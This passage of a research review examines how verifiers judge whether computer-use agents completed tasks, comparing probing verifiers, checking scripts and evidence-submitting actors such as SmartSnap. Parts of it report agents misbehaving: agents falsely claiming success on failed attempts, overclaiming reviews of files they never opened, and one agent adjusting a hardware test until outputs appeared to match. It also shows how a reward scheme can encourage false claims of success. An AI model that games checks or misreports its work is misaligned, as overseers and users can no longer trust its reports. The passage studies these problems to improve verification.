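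SCOUT's safety verdicts had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 75.4 on AutoElicit-Bench, a set of ordinary-looking tasks that can lead agents into harmful actions. The score fell to 53.1 when one prompt covered both stages, and to 69.7 when the stages were separate but SCOUT had no record of the actor's actions. Without that record, SCOUT also used more tokens, apparently because it had to reconstruct what the actor had done. VAGEN and IRA, adapted to judge safety with the same model, scored only 29.4 and 38.9. A passive judge that read every screenshot scored 69.1, so access to the software did little to help a verifier that didn't know what to look for. Each interactive verifier judged its own set of attempts, which makes small differences unreliable, but these gaps are large.

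### Following the actor to the wrong place

If the actor worked in the wrong place, a verifier that follows the actor's trajectory will look there too. Suppose a user asks the actor to add a school meeting to the family calendar, but the actor adds it to the work calendar. A verifier that follows the list of actions opens the work calendar, finds a meeting with the right title and time, and may accept the attempt. Sun and colleagues' rule that the actor's claims can't confirm success doesn't prevent this mistake, because the meeting really is on the work calendar.

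The actor's written reasoning is a particularly poor guide, since it may describe what the actor believed instead of what happened. Cui and colleagues tested VAGEN without the step that removes the actor's plans and intentions. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 82.8% on the weaker actor's attempts, but only from 83.1% to 82.8% on the stronger actor's. SCOUT also removes the reasoning and keeps the actions. Removing the reasoning protects the verifier from false claims, but the record still includes any action taken in the wrong calendar.

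Ignoring the trajectory is also risky, because an actor can do a task correctly by an unusual route. Cui and colleagues describe an actor that was asked to change Chrome's language to Korean and did so with shell commands instead of the browser's settings. The benchmark's script accepted only one kind of solution, so it marked the attempt as a failure. The commands would have shown a verifier where to look for the change.

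In another example from Cui and colleagues, the user wants a new column in a table that occupies columns A and B. The actor put the new column in D, but the script checked only column C and rejected the attempt. They blame the ambiguous instruction and count the attempt as a success that the script wrongly failed. From the trajectory, a verifier would know to look in column D, but not whether leaving column C empty is acceptable. If the user had asked for column C, the same evidence would show a failure.

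A verifier can reduce the risk by setting the conditions for success before it reads the trajectory. Rosset and colleagues' Universal Verifier and ProRe's reasoner do this, so the actor's mistakes can't influence those conditions. Wang and colleagues' Judge and SCOUT write their checks after reading the actor's actions. The Judge is prompted to take requirements only from the user's task, but a model that has just read about an event in the work calendar may still write a check for the work calendar.

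A verifier could take the conditions from the instruction and use the trajectory only to find the evidence. For the school meeting, the condition would be that the event is in the family calendar. The actor's actions would show which calendar app to open, and perhaps that the event went into the work calendar, but the verifier would still have to check the family calendar. Unsafe side effects need a separate search that starts from the trajectory, because the instruction won't mention them.

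## Can checking alter or destroy the state being checked?

Suppose again that an actor corrects the date in a report but the file on disk still has the old one. A verifier could check whether the correction was saved by closing the document and reopening it. When it tries to close the window, the editor displays a prompt to save the changes, which already shows that the correction is unsaved. A careful verifier therefore presses Cancel and reports a failure. If the verifier instead presses Save, the file becomes correct and the failed attempt looks like a success. If it presses Don't Save, it can still reach the right verdict, but it discards the only copy of the correction.

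Pressing Save puts a saved document and an unsaved one into the same state, so a verifier that then looks only at the document can't tell which one the actor left. Lee and Yannakakis studied inputs that merge states in this way in finite-state machines.

Checking can make the verdict wrong, damage the user's work, or both. In training, researchers usually discard the machine after each attempt, so only the verdict matters, but on a person's own computer the work matters too. For example, opening an email normally marks it as read. If the user asked the actor to leave a message unread as a reminder, a verifier that opens the message undoes the task.

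### Near misses and risky instructions

The published runs include some near misses. In the Do Not Disturb run, Cui and colleagues' verifier opened Ubuntu's power menu by mistake. That menu has the commands for logging out and shutting down, so another stray click could have put any unsaved work at risk. In the receipt run, Shi and colleagues' verifier double-clicked twice in the file manager, failed to open the image, and pressed Enter. It then detected that the keyboard focus was in a search or location field. Pressing Enter did no harm there, but in another window it might have confirmed a deletion.

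The tuition reminder was more fragile. The actor had added four recipients to a draft, but the email program displayed an error message that it couldn't save the draft, so the recipients may have existed only in the open window. Shi and colleagues' verifier read them through the accessibility tree without changing the window. Closing the window to look in the drafts folder might have destroyed the result.

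A verifier's instructions can lead it to change the state it is checking. In ProRe, by Dai and colleagues, the prompt for writing probing tasks gives example requests and asks the reasoner to match their tone. Two of the examples ask for changes, one to make a calendar's weeks start on Monday and one to mark *Hamlet* as read in a reading app. If the user had asked for that calendar change and the reasoner copied the example's wording, the evaluator agent would make the change itself and then find the task complete, even if the actor had failed.

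An evaluator agent asked only to confirm a state can produce that state itself. In one of Dai and colleagues' tasks, the user wants the contacts app open and its permission pop-ups cleared. The probing task is to verify that the app is open and that no pop-ups are visible. If the actor never opened the app, the evaluator agent may open it to look for pop-ups and dismiss any that appear, so that both conditions hold by the end of the probe.

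ProRe's rule against counting effects that the evaluator agent caused should catch such cases if the models can tell the two agents' effects apart. Wang and colleagues' Judge has less information for this because it never receives the Probe's actions. If the Probe accidentally saves a file, the Judge is shown only that the file was saved. A second round of probing also starts from the altered state, with no record of what altered it. Ignoring an accidental deletion may correct the verdict, but it doesn't restore the file.

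### Why the verifier can't start again

Researchers can restore the prepared machine on which an actor's task starts as often as they like, but the terminal state comes from one particular run. Wang and colleagues therefore allow only one verification attempt per terminal state, a limit they call the *single-attempt constraint*.

One way around the constraint would be to copy the whole virtual machine as a snapshot before the verifier touches anything. The snapshot has to include the machine's memory, because unsaved edits and open dialogs may exist nowhere else. Cui and colleagues object that restoring snapshots is slow and takes a lot of storage, but they give no measurements.

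The storage seems manageable, by a rough estimate. Wang and colleagues used virtual machines with 4 GiB of memory for some of their desktop tests, and trained their actor on 64 attempts per batch. Copying the memory of 64 such machines would take up to 256 GiB, plus any changes to their disks. That is a lot of storage for each batch, but the copies can be deleted after the verdicts. So for software that runs entirely on one machine, the single-attempt constraint may be mostly an engineering problem.

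Restoring the computer does not undo changes on a remote server. If the actor has sent a message or paid a bill, the message stays in the recipient's inbox and the money stays in the payee's account.

### Replaying the actor's steps

Researchers can also rebuild the terminal state by repeating the actor's recorded actions on a fresh machine. But a page may load more slowly the second time, or a pop-up may cover a button, and later actions then land in the wrong place. If each action has a 99% chance of having the same effect as before, a 15-step attempt replays correctly 86% of the time and a 28-step attempt 75% of the time.

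Replay seems to work better than this on local desktop tasks. Only six of Shi and colleagues' 327 candidate attempts were unstable. But most of the attempts were fairly short, and only 50 of the 321 in the final set had more than 20 steps.

A replay's success is also hard to confirm from screenshots, because a replay of the date correction can end on the right window even if the save failed.

ProRe's parallel probing also depends on replayed copies of the actor's terminal state. The system finds each button or field by approximately matching its properties and meaning, so a small change in layout need not break the replay, but it could also select the wrong note when two have similar names. Dai and colleagues don't report how often the copies matched the original. Parallel probing improved ProRe's verdicts, which suggests that most copies were good enough, although a majority vote would hide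 an occasional bad one.

Parallel probing did better than repeatedly rewriting the probe. This may be partly because it used fresh copies, and not only because the reasoner had limited knowledge of interfaces. If the rewritten probes all ran on the same phone, each one inherited any changes that earlier probes had made.

Replaying an attempt also repeats its effects outside the device. If the task is to send a text message, a successful actor sends one message, and replaying the attempt on four connected phones would send four more.

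### Telling the verifier not to change anything

Cui and colleagues let the verifier inspect the machine but not change it. If no probe changes the machine, several verifications can run on it one after another without a reset. The prompt forbids actions such as creating files or buying things, and a second model helps judge whether an action would alter key evidence.

These restrictions rely on models following instructions and correctly predicting what their actions will do. Prediction is easier for a shell command, whose text describes what it will do, than for a click, whose effect depends on what is under the pointer. Wang and colleagues also rely on instructions. In their web prompt, they tell the Probe never to edit, send, submit or purchase anything. In their desktop prompt, they forbid saving, deleting and editing, but they also supply the computer's password for commands that need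 administrator rights.

Limiting the verifier's permissions would be a stronger safeguard. Cui and colleagues recommend this for real use, along with isolating the verifier in a sandbox, and warn that a verifier could otherwise delete files or change settings by accident. But limiting permissions doesn't work in every case. For example, a mail program needs permission to mark messages as read, and the verifier can trigger that change just by opening a message.

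Cui and colleagues tested the read-only rule by running VAGEN several times per attempt, with and without the rule, and taking a majority vote. Accuracy was only slightly lower without the rule. They infer that verification consists mostly of reading and rarely alters key evidence.

The inference is reasonable for frequent damage, but the test could easily miss rare damage. Assume that the verifications ran in turn on one machine and would all have been correct on an undisturbed success. Let d be the chance that a verification destroys the evidence after reading it, so that every later one wrongly reports a failure. With 2k + 1 verifications, the majority is wrong if the damage happens during any of the first k, which has probability

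1 − (1 − d)^k

If d is 1%, three verifications lose 1% of the successes and five lose about 2%. Out of the roughly 236 successes in Cui and colleagues' comparison, three verifications would lose two or three and five would lose about five, too few to distinguish from chance. A researcher collecting rewards could accept damage in one check out of a hundred, but someone whose files are at stake might not. The test also doesn't detect changes that leave the verdict the same, such as a message marked as read during an unrelated check.

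### Recording the true outcome before or after the probe

Researchers measuring a verifier's accuracy also have to decide when to run the checking script. To train their Judge, Wang and colleagues record the script's result before the Probe starts. Shi and colleagues run the script after the verifier has finished.

Suppose the actor saved a file correctly, but the verifier deletes it by accident and reports a failure. That verdict counts as wrong if the script runs before the verifier and right if it runs afterwards. The earlier result matters for rewarding the actor, because the actor did the task. Shi and colleagues run the script afterwards because each test uses a replayed desktop, which may differ from the original. This way they compare the verdict with the state of the machine the verifier used, but a verifier can also get credit for reporting a failure it caused.

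Their results suggest that something changed. The table shows how the scripts labelled the same 321 attempts after different verifiers had finished. The last column counts clicks, typing and similar interface actions, as calculated from the reported tool use.

| Verifier | Successes | Failures | Interface actions per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four passive judges | 171 | 150 | 0 |
| IRA with GPT-5.4 | 164 | 157 | about 0.3 |
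| IRA with Qwen3.6 | 157 | 164 | about 3.7 |
| IRA with GPT-5.5 | 152 | 169 | about 0.15 |

After IRA's checks, there were between 7 and 19 fewer successes. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to verifiers altering the environment, but careless clicking doesn't explain the pattern very well. IRA with GPT-5.5 lost the most successes, although it used the interface least, about 48 times across 321 attempts. Shell commands can also change a machine, but most of those in the published runs only read files. Imperfect replays could explain some of the losses, though Shi and colleagues had already removed the attempts they found unstable. The totals alone aren't enough to separate these causes.

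The changed labels could affect the comparison between verifiers. With GPT-5.5, at least 19 labels differ from those used for the passive judges, which could raise or lower IRA's accuracy by about six points. IRA led the same model with only screenshots by 8.4 points, so those 19 labels couldn't explain the whole lead. Running the script both before and after each probe would help show what changed the labels. A difference between the two results would suggest that the cause was the verifier or something else that happened during its work. A change already present before the probe would come from the replay.

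### The tasks that benchmarks leave out

A fair comparison of verifiers requires giving each one the same final state, so researchers select attempts that replay consistently. Wang and colleagues replayed every attempt in their test set six times. They kept an attempt only if the script gave the same result each time and the last three screenshots looked nearly the same across replays. They don't report how many attempts they discarded. They also left out OSWorld tasks that need network access or Google Drive. Cui and colleagues left out the Google Drive tasks too. For web tasks, Wang and colleagues used WebArena's test websites and told the Probe not to leave them.

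This selection probably makes probing look safer than it is. Attempts that end with an unsaved edit or a dialog that appeared at a particular moment are less likely to replay the same way, and these states are also the easiest for a probe to disturb. The remaining attempts tend to have repeatable outcomes, such as a saved file or a stored setting, which a few stray clicks are less likely to change.

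Researchers have done very little testing on sent messages and payments in live accounts. They can't repeat a real payment six times to see whether it ends the same way, or let several verifiers explore the same bank account as if each were the first. Yet accidental changes could do the most harm in these cases. A page that confirms a payment may also have buttons to repeat or cancel it, which a verifier could click by mistake. Shi and colleagues' verifier missed VLC's close button three times in a row.

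## When can code read the hidden state instead, and what if nothing can?

A checking script reads the stored result directly, without navigating menus. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024), the set of phone tasks used in several of the tests above, has a script for each of its 116 tasks. In one task, the actor has to send a particular text message to a particular number. A verifier working through the interface would open the messaging app, find the conversation and read the last few messages. *AndroidWorld* instead uses one function that searches the messaging database for a message with the right number and text and returns true or false.

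The same approach works for other kinds of stored state. The right-hand column of the table describes AndroidWorld's own checks.

| Task | Checking through the interface | Checking with code |
|---|---|---|
| Send a text message | Open the messaging app, find the conversation, read the message | Search the messaging database for the number and text |
| Save a drawing in the Pictures folder | Open a file manager, go to the folder, look for the name | Test whether a file exists at that path |
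| Turn on Wi-Fi | Open the settings, find the network page, look at the switch | Read the Wi-Fi setting |

When code reads the hidden state, the depth of the menus and the number of items no longer matter. In the invented case of the 40 photos, if the copyright lines are in the image files, one command can read them all, and the cost ratio falls from 6 to about 0.14.

Some of what a user sees on screen is not stored. When the actor must set a timer without starting it, AndroidWorld's script reads the text description of the screen, presumably because the app hasn't saved the timer.

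### Access, knowledge and someone to write the check

The script first needs access to the machine. For AndroidWorld, Rawles and colleagues chose apps that require no login and can keep their data on the phone. When Sun and colleagues tested VeriCUA, the verifier had administrator access to an emulated phone, so it could read every database that AndroidWorld's own scripts could. On an ordinary phone, one program doesn't normally have this much access to another's data.

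Desktop applications are more open, but reading their state can still take preparation. For *OSWorld*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) opened debugging ports in Chrome and VLC, wrote extensions for the code editor VS Code, and sometimes used reverse-engineering tools, for example to decrypt account information in Thunderbird. Their 369 tasks needed 134 different evaluation functions.

A script that can read the hidden state can still give the wrong result if it looks in the wrong place. *OpenComputer* describes a task in darktable, a photo editor, in which the actor had to import three images, give them star ratings and attach a tag to each. The actor did everything correctly, but the checker marked four of the ten conditions as failed, all of them about the tag. It looked for the tag's name in the database library.db, but darktable now keeps tag names in data.db. The query returned an error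 because the table didn't exist, and the checker counted the error as a missing tag.

Someone also has to write the check and keep it working. XLANG Lab, which maintains OSWorld, spent more than 400 hours checking the tasks before their release in 2024. Users still reported about 300 problems, and according to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), a team of about ten people took roughly two months to deal with them. Some checking scripts had stopped working because websites changed their layout or began to block automated visitors. *OSUniverse* (2025), another benchmark for interface agents, had criticized OSWorld's scripts for this weakness on live websites.

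A model can write checks much faster. In Sun and colleagues' phone tests, one verification took about 100 seconds. The model spent about half of that writing the checks and a third evaluating the results. Inspecting the phone beforehand and running the queries took less than ten seconds in total. With this kind of access, deciding what to read and interpreting the answer take much longer than reading the hidden state.

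### Commands and clicks in the same verifier

When VAGEN had commands but couldn't click or type, it took far fewer steps and lost 3.7 points of accuracy. Cui and colleagues also tested it with the interface but without shell commands and Python. Its average rose from 17.4 steps to 19.7 and from 11.9 screenshots to 18.7, while its accuracy fell by only 1.1 points. The results were similar with the weaker actor, with accuracy losses of 4.1 points without the interface and 0.5 without commands. On these desktop tasks, commands mainly shortened the checking, while the interface made it more accurate.

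This seems odd because the labels in the test came from scripts that mostly read files and settings, so code could reach most of the outcomes, at least with the preparation that Xie and colleagues describe. A model with a command line but no script probably didn't know where many of the settings were, and a folder of configuration files may lack the labels that help a newcomer find things on a settings page. The model's short checks also suggest that it often gave a verdict early instead of continuing to search.

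Sun and colleagues found a much larger benefit from code on AndroidWorld. Using only the interface, their verifier reached a verdict on 45% of the attempts and recognized 58% of the successes. When it could also query files and databases, it reached a verdict on 82% of the attempts and recognized 88% of the successes. Both versions accepted three of the 41 failed attempts. Every correct verdict that code added relied on a file or an app's stored data.

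The two tests differ in more than the device. Sun and colleagues' verifier inspects the phone before writing any checks, and because it prioritizes stored evidence, the interface-only version starts at a disadvantage.

### Scripts compared with model judges

*OpenComputer* most directly compares prepared scripts with a model that reads recordings. Its 1,000 tasks cover 33 desktop applications, each with an average of about 18 functions for inspecting its state. People, scripts and a model judge assessed the same 120 completed attempts using the same list of conditions. The scripts matched the human verdict on 113 attempts, and the model judge matched it on 95.

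The judge could request more screenshots from the recording, but it couldn't act in the software. The result therefore shows that code outperformed a passive judge, and an interactive verifier might have done better. The choice of tasks also favored the scripts. *OpenComputer* left out 17 tasks because code could not fully check them. In the diagram editor Draw.io, for example, a script can confirm that an arrow exists but may be unable to check whether it visibly connects the right two boxes.

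The scripts reached this level only after repairs. Models had written them and tested them on the real applications. Agents then carried out 450 simple calibration tasks, and comparing the scripts' results with a model's judgment exposed script errors in 76 cases. An automatic repair process fixed 68 of them. The scripts' agreement with human labels rose from 85.2% before the repairs to 94.1% afterwards. A judge that makes mistakes can therefore help find faults in a more accurate script, because their disagreements show where to look. However, this comparison misses cases where the script and the judge make the same mistake.

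The generated scripts in Sun and colleagues' comparison take less work. A model writes a script for each task without seeing the recording or inspecting the application first, then runs it once with full access to the machine. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that agreed with the benchmarks' scripts.

| Tasks | Passive judge | Generated script | Sun and colleagues' VeriCUA |
|---|---|---|---|
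| AndroidWorld | 78.4 | 82.4 | 90.5 |
| OSWorld | 73.4 | 75.9 | 79.5 |
| ScienceBoard | 71.6 | 76.9 | 86.4 |

The generated scripts beat the passive judge on all three sets, but their ScienceBoard result is less impressive because the actor failed 76.3% of those tasks, so a verifier that rejected every attempt would have been almost as accurate. VeriCUA did better than the scripts on all three sets. The scripts still recognized more of the successes on OSWorld (78% against 71%) and ScienceBoard (73% against 60%), partly because VeriCUA's withheld verdicts count as rejections. The scripts also used fewer tokens and less time, at about 16,000 tokens and 60 seconds per phone attempt, compared with 39,000 tokens and 97 seconds for VeriCUA.

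### Correct work that a script rejects

Even carefully written scripts often reject good work. Cui and colleagues audited OSWorld-Verified after XLANG Lab's repairs, using two annotators. The scripts had failed about 159 attempts. One annotator found that 37 of these were wrongly failed and the other found 35, and they agreed on 34, so roughly one in five of the failure verdicts was wrong.

One of these was the attempt that changed Chrome's language to Korean with shell commands, although a script that reads only the final state should accept any method that produces it. XLANG Lab found a related fault in tasks its researchers had marked as impossible. For example, the benchmark's expected answer to a VS Code task was that the background couldn't be customized, but an agent customized it by installing an extension.

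In another case, the actor had to identify a photograph of Mount Hua in China and rename the file after it. The actor chose "Mount Huashan.jpg", which the script rejected because it wasn't on the list of accepted names. That list included "Mount Hua.jpg", "Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg". The last of these is redundant in the same way as the actor's name, since *shan* means mountain. A longer list would fix this case, but the next actor might use Chinese characters. A model that reads the filename would easily recognize any of these names.

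VeriCUA combines the two by having code fetch the facts and a model judge their meaning where an exact comparison would be too rigid. This makes the verdict less repeatable, however. Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Graders?*, gave a model judge three identical copies of the same work and got scores of 0, 0.125 and 0.175, while a script gave all three the same score. (This is a group at Scale AI, a different one from the Shi and colleagues who built IRA.)

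Verifiers can help find the scripts' mistakes. The verdicts from Sun and colleagues' VeriCUA contradicted the benchmark's labels on 81 of 814 recorded attempts. A different model, given neither verdict, agreed with VeriCUA in 51 of those cases and with the benchmark in 20, and was inconclusive in the other ten. This is good reason to inspect the 81 labels, but it doesn't establish that 51 are wrong. The second model was given only the actor's log and up to ten screenshots, so it couldn't check a hidden outcome that the script might have read correctly.

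### Faulty work that a script accepts

In their audit, Cui and colleagues found no false positives among the roughly 202 attempts that the scripts had passed. If the audit caught every mistake, probably fewer than 1.5% of the scripts' passing verdicts are wrong, but annotators who saw only the recordings could have missed a hidden failure.

The procedure around a script can hide an actor's failure to save its work. After the actor stops, OpenComputer's test program tries to save the work in applications where saving matters. OSWorld also saves files before running the scripts for some tasks. Suppose the actor corrected the date in a report but never saved the file. The test program saves it, the script finds the right date, and the attempt passes. This suits a benchmark meant to test editing, but it removes the evidence of whether the actor saved its work.

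Scripts can also miss errors in plain view, because a script checks only what its author thought of. The Scale AI group used coding models to generate 603 checks for office tasks, and all of them gave full marks to a correct reference answer. The group then altered the most important number in the finished document for each of 38 tasks. None of the 38 graders failed the altered document, and 25 gave it full marks. The other 13 marked down one item for the error, but averaging that item with the rest lowered the total score by 0.4% to 10.7%.

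This doesn't contradict Cui and colleagues' audit, since OSWorld's scripts were written by hand for narrower tasks, but it does show that a script's success on a correct answer is weak evidence that it works. The Scale AI group recommends testing each check on deliberately damaged work and making the central facts pass or fail on their own. For a setting such as Do Not Disturb, the test would be to run the script once with the switch on and once with it off, and confirm that the verdict changes.

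### When the result is on someone else's server

All of these scripts work only if they can read the place where the result is. For a payment or a message, that place may belong to a bank or another person. The outcome may also not exist yet when the actor stops, in which case even a perfect reading of the state at that point wouldn't show whether the task succeeded.

For example, the AndroidWorld script finds the text message in the phone's own database, which shows that the phone recorded it, but not that anyone received it. That doesn't matter in a benchmark where the phone is an emulator and nobody is waiting for the message. On a real phone, it would matter to a user who asked the agent to tell a friend about a changed meeting place. The next table gives three invented cases in which the user's own application doesn't reliably show whether the task succeeded.

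| What has happened | What the user's application may show | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The bank has received a payment order but not completed it | A confirmation page and a new entry in the transaction list | The bank's record a day or two later, or the payee's account |
| A mail server has accepted a message that it later fails to deliver | A copy in the sent folder | The recipient's inbox, or a later failure notice |
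| An app displays a change before the server confirms it, and the server rejects it | The new value | A fresh copy from the server |

A second visit through the same application may repeat the first error. Many applications change the screen at once and send the request in the background so that they feel fast. They may also keep a local copy of the data and display it when the user returns. A verifier that leaves the page and reopens it may then see the same unconfirmed copy that the actor saw.

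A second look helps only if it could give a different result from the first. Suppose, as an invented example, that the server rejects 10% of changes and the application wrongly displays half of those as successful. Among the attempts that appear successful, the share of failures is 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. If the verifier reopens the page and sees the same local copy, that share doesn't change. If it gets a fresh copy that reveals nine in ten of these failures, the share falls to 0.005/0.905, or about 0.6%.

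Checking two places on the same device has the same limitation. Sun and colleagues' verifier writes two checks for a requirement. One might read an app's database and the other its screen, but the database and screen may both contain the same unconfirmed change. The verifier's rules keep it from relying on the actor's account of the outcome, but it can still rely on what the application shows or stores.

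A reload helps if it makes the application request the data from the server again. Reloading can reveal a rejected change, but it can't show whether a pending payment will go through. If the page has just submitted a form, reloading can resubmit it, so opening the transaction list separately is safer.

A second account can show what the other party sees. If the actor shared a document with a colleague, logging in as the colleague would show whether the document arrived and the permissions were right. Testers can do this because they can create both accounts. A verifier working for an ordinary user usually can't open the recipient's mailbox, and the user probably wouldn't want it to.

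The server's record is the best evidence when the verifier can get it. Some of Xie and colleagues' scripts fetch files from cloud services, and some retrieve current values from live websites during evaluation. For a bank payment, the bank would have to let programs query the account, and the user would have to authorize access. The verifier would also need to know what each status means, since "accepted" may mean only that the bank has queued the payment.

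### Withholding the verdict

If none of these sources is available, the verifier can leave the attempt undecided. On OSWorld, Sun and colleagues' VeriCUA gave a verdict on 78% of the attempts, and 88.7% of those verdicts agreed with the benchmark's scripts. The corresponding figures were 82% and 95.1% on AndroidWorld, and 70% and 91.6% on ScienceBoard.

Some of VeriCUA's apparent errors on OSWorld may come from mistakes in the scripts. VeriCUA accepted 28 attempts that the scripts had marked as failures, and Sun and colleagues conclude that the scripts were wrong about 18 of them. With those corrections, VeriCUA would have been right in about 95% of the cases it decided.

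The published rates also imply that it withheld a verdict on about 79 of the 361 OSWorld attempts, of which some 42 were successes and 37 were failures. Counting these undecided attempts as failures would therefore be wrong about half the time. Sun and colleagues found the same problem when they combined several passes over a set of mostly difficult phone attempts. A majority vote that counted undecided passes as failures marked about 20 successful attempts as failed. When the system instead kept any verdict agreed on by the passes that reached one, it marked two successful attempts as failed.

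Different evidence can settle some of the open cases. Three combined passes using code and text descriptions of the screen decided 78% of those phone attempts. Adding a fourth pass that could also look at images raised this to 87%. More passes wouldn't help with a payment that the bank hasn't completed, because no source on the device has the answer yet. The verifier would have to check again the next day, which Sun and colleagues' procedure doesn't do. In the meantime, the verifier could tell the user that the payment is pending rather than guess.

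Withholding a verdict works only if the verifier detects that evidence is missing. In the text message example, the entry in the phone's database would satisfy the rules, so VeriCUA would report a success even if the message never arrived. VeriCUA would withhold a verdict if its requirements included "the friend received the message". But its prompt allows only requirements that the instruction implies, and an instruction to send a message doesn't clearly imply that someone received it.

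## Can the acting agent be made to show the evidence itself?

An actor that has just sent an email can reach the sent folder in a click or two and knows which message to look for. A verifier that checks later has to work out where to look and which message matters. *SmartSnap* (Cai, Qin and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains the actor to finish the task and then collect a few views of the software that prove it. A separate model still gives the verdict, but it reads only what the actor submits and never opens the software.

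### Submitting proof

In SmartSnap, the actor has an extra tool called *submit*, which ends the attempt. The actor calls it with a short message and a list of step numbers. For each number, the surrounding program takes the action and the software's response from its log and passes them to the verifier. Because they come from the log, the actor can't make up a screen, so the submitted steps are observed evidence, although the message is still only a claim.

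The actor's prompt sets out three principles for choosing the steps:

- **Completeness:** include every step needed to prove the result, so that the verifier doesn't reject good work for lack of proof.
- **Conciseness:** leave out everything else, since irrelevant steps can mislead the verifier. The prompt asks for one to three steps.
- **Creativity:** if the recording contains no proof, take extra actions to produce some.

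The creativity principle deals with hidden state. In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, the actor installs a browser extension by clicking a button in a dialog. The dialog then closes without showing whether the installation worked, so the actor looks for the extension's icon in the toolbar and submits that view as evidence.

The training reward has four parts:

R = R_format + R_validity + R_complete + R_concise

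In the experiment, the actor earned 0.2 for relevant evidence and another 0.8 if the evidence proved success. Evidence of failure, such as a view of the Wi-Fi switch still on when the task was to turn it off, also counted as relevant. The actor lost 1.0 for a badly formatted submission, and it received a small penalty that grew with the number of steps it submitted. The verifier was instructed to assume that anything not shown didn't happen. It judged each submission three times, and the attempt counted as a success if at least two of the judgments were favorable.

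### The AndroidLab experiment

Cai and colleagues trained four open models on 726 phone tasks and tested them on AndroidLab's 138 tasks, which cover nine apps. The "snapshots" were text descriptions of the screen instead of images, because the experiment was meant to test planning more than vision. Each model first learned from attempts in which two much larger models, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, did the tasks and submitted evidence. It was then trained by reinforcement learning (GRPO), with DeepSeek-R1 as the verifier. The table gives the percentage of test tasks completed.

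| Model | Prompted only | Trained on ordinary examples | Trained on examples with evidence | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 5.1 | 20.3 | 23.9 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.3 | 20.3 | 30.2 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.1 | 19.6 | 26.8 | 36.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.1 | 22.5 | 29.0 | 34.8 |

Qwen3-8B scored the same as DeepSeek V3.1, one of its teachers. The largest improvement over prompting is 26 points, but reinforcement learning accounts for at most 9.4 of them, or 13 tasks, and almost none with Qwen2.5-7B. Each score has a standard error of about four points, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

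Cai and colleagues argue that learning to find evidence also makes the actor better at the tasks. The experiment can't confirm this, because no model went through the same reinforcement learning without submitting evidence. The two sets of examples also contained different demonstrations, and better demonstrations may explain part of the gap between the middle columns.

Cai and colleagues don't report how often the verifier accepted failed attempts, or whether it was more accurate with the selected steps than with the whole recording. For hidden state, this is the more serious omission. The test scores came from another passive judge, GLM4, which read the full recordings. GLM4 also found that the actors improved, so it is less likely that they had merely learned to fool DeepSeek-R1, but both judges could have accepted a change that failed without leaving a trace in the recordings.

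By the end of training, the actors submitted about 1.5 steps per attempt as evidence. Their attempts also became shorter on both the training and test tasks. Attempt length includes the steps for doing the task and the steps for collecting evidence, so it doesn't show how many steps went to evidence alone. An actor that makes fewer mistakes can take several extra steps to collect evidence and still finish sooner. LLaMA3.1-8B mostly learned to submit its last screen, which suggests that it did little extra work to find evidence.

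### The cost of getting to the evidence

In the earlier invented example of a switch at the end of a four-step menu path, the panel might close when the actor clicks the switch. The actor would then need two steps to reopen the panel and look, while a verifier starting from the desktop would need five. If the panel stayed open, the actor would need no extra steps, because the screen after its click would already show the result.

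Most of this saving comes from the actor already knowing where to look. In the Do Not Disturb attempt, it had just used the panel that VAGEN had to search for.

For some tasks, having the actor show the evidence saves no work. After the book purchase, the actor and the verifier would each need two clicks to reach the order page. After the batch edit of 40 photos, either one would have to open 40 information panels, and three submitted steps can't show them all. The actor's extra steps also add time in ordinary use, when a user may be waiting for the task to finish.

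The actor can record how things looked before it changed them, which no later verifier can do. If the task is to take two photos, for example, a record of the gallery before the first one shows how many photos it already held.

### The actor chooses what to show

The actor chooses which views to submit as evidence, so the verdict can be wrong even when every view is genuine. This can happen in at least three ways.

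The actor may leave out a failure. A strict verifier will detect this if the user asked for two settings and the actor shows only one, but not if the failure is a side effect that the instruction doesn't mention, such as a deleted contact. The actor could also submit step 12, where a switch is on, and leave out step 15, where it accidentally turned the switch back off.

The actor may submit evidence that shows a value it has entered but not yet saved. In one of Cai and colleagues' cases, the trained actor recorded an expense and submitted the steps in which it had filled in the amount, date and category. Those screens would look the same if the app had failed to save the expense, so the entry in the list of transactions is much better evidence.

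Finally, the actor may show the right thing in the wrong account. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar mistake in programming. An agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded its work to the main repository and reported that it was done. But the pull request it was supposed to update followed a branch in the contributor's own copy of the repository, so the upload didn't update it.

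An actor can make these mistakes without intending to deceive. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) examined 71 failed attempts at OSWorld tasks. The actor claimed success in 64 of them and never declared a failure. The paper found no evidence of strategic deception, though in some attempts the actor wrote that it was going in circles and then reported success. An actor that wrongly believes it has succeeded will look for evidence that fits that belief.

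*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes a hardware design task in which an agent had to match the design's video output to a reference and built its own model for the comparison. When its model and the design's output didn't match, the agent adjusted the test until they appeared to. It compared frame 60 of the model with frame 40 of the output, found no difference, and took this as proof that the design was exact.

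Omissions are common in written reports too. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files, and in 68% of the runs the agent didn't open every file. The agent claimed a full review in 53% of those incomplete runs and didn't mention the unopened files in another 28%, though the prompts put no pressure on it to hide anything. The tasks didn't involve interfaces, and the agents hadn't been trained to supply proof, so the rates may not apply to SmartSnap.

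SmartSnap's reward adds some pressure to claim success falsely. The verifier's prompt requires a verdict of failure whenever the actor admits failing, so an honest admission with relevant evidence earns 0.2. A false claim of success with relevant evidence also earns 0.2 if the verifier rejects it, but 1.0 if the verifier accepts it. If f is the chance of acceptance, the false claim earns 0.2 + 0.8f on average, which is never less than the admission earns. Judging the evidence three times doesn't help much, because a genuine view of the wrong account will look right every time.

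*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) includes a final instruction for coding agents to run what they changed and look at the result, or to say "unverified" if they can't. An actor trained with SmartSnap could similarly report a pending payment as unverified, but the reward would have to stop counting uncertainty as failure.

### Cheap checks on the evidence

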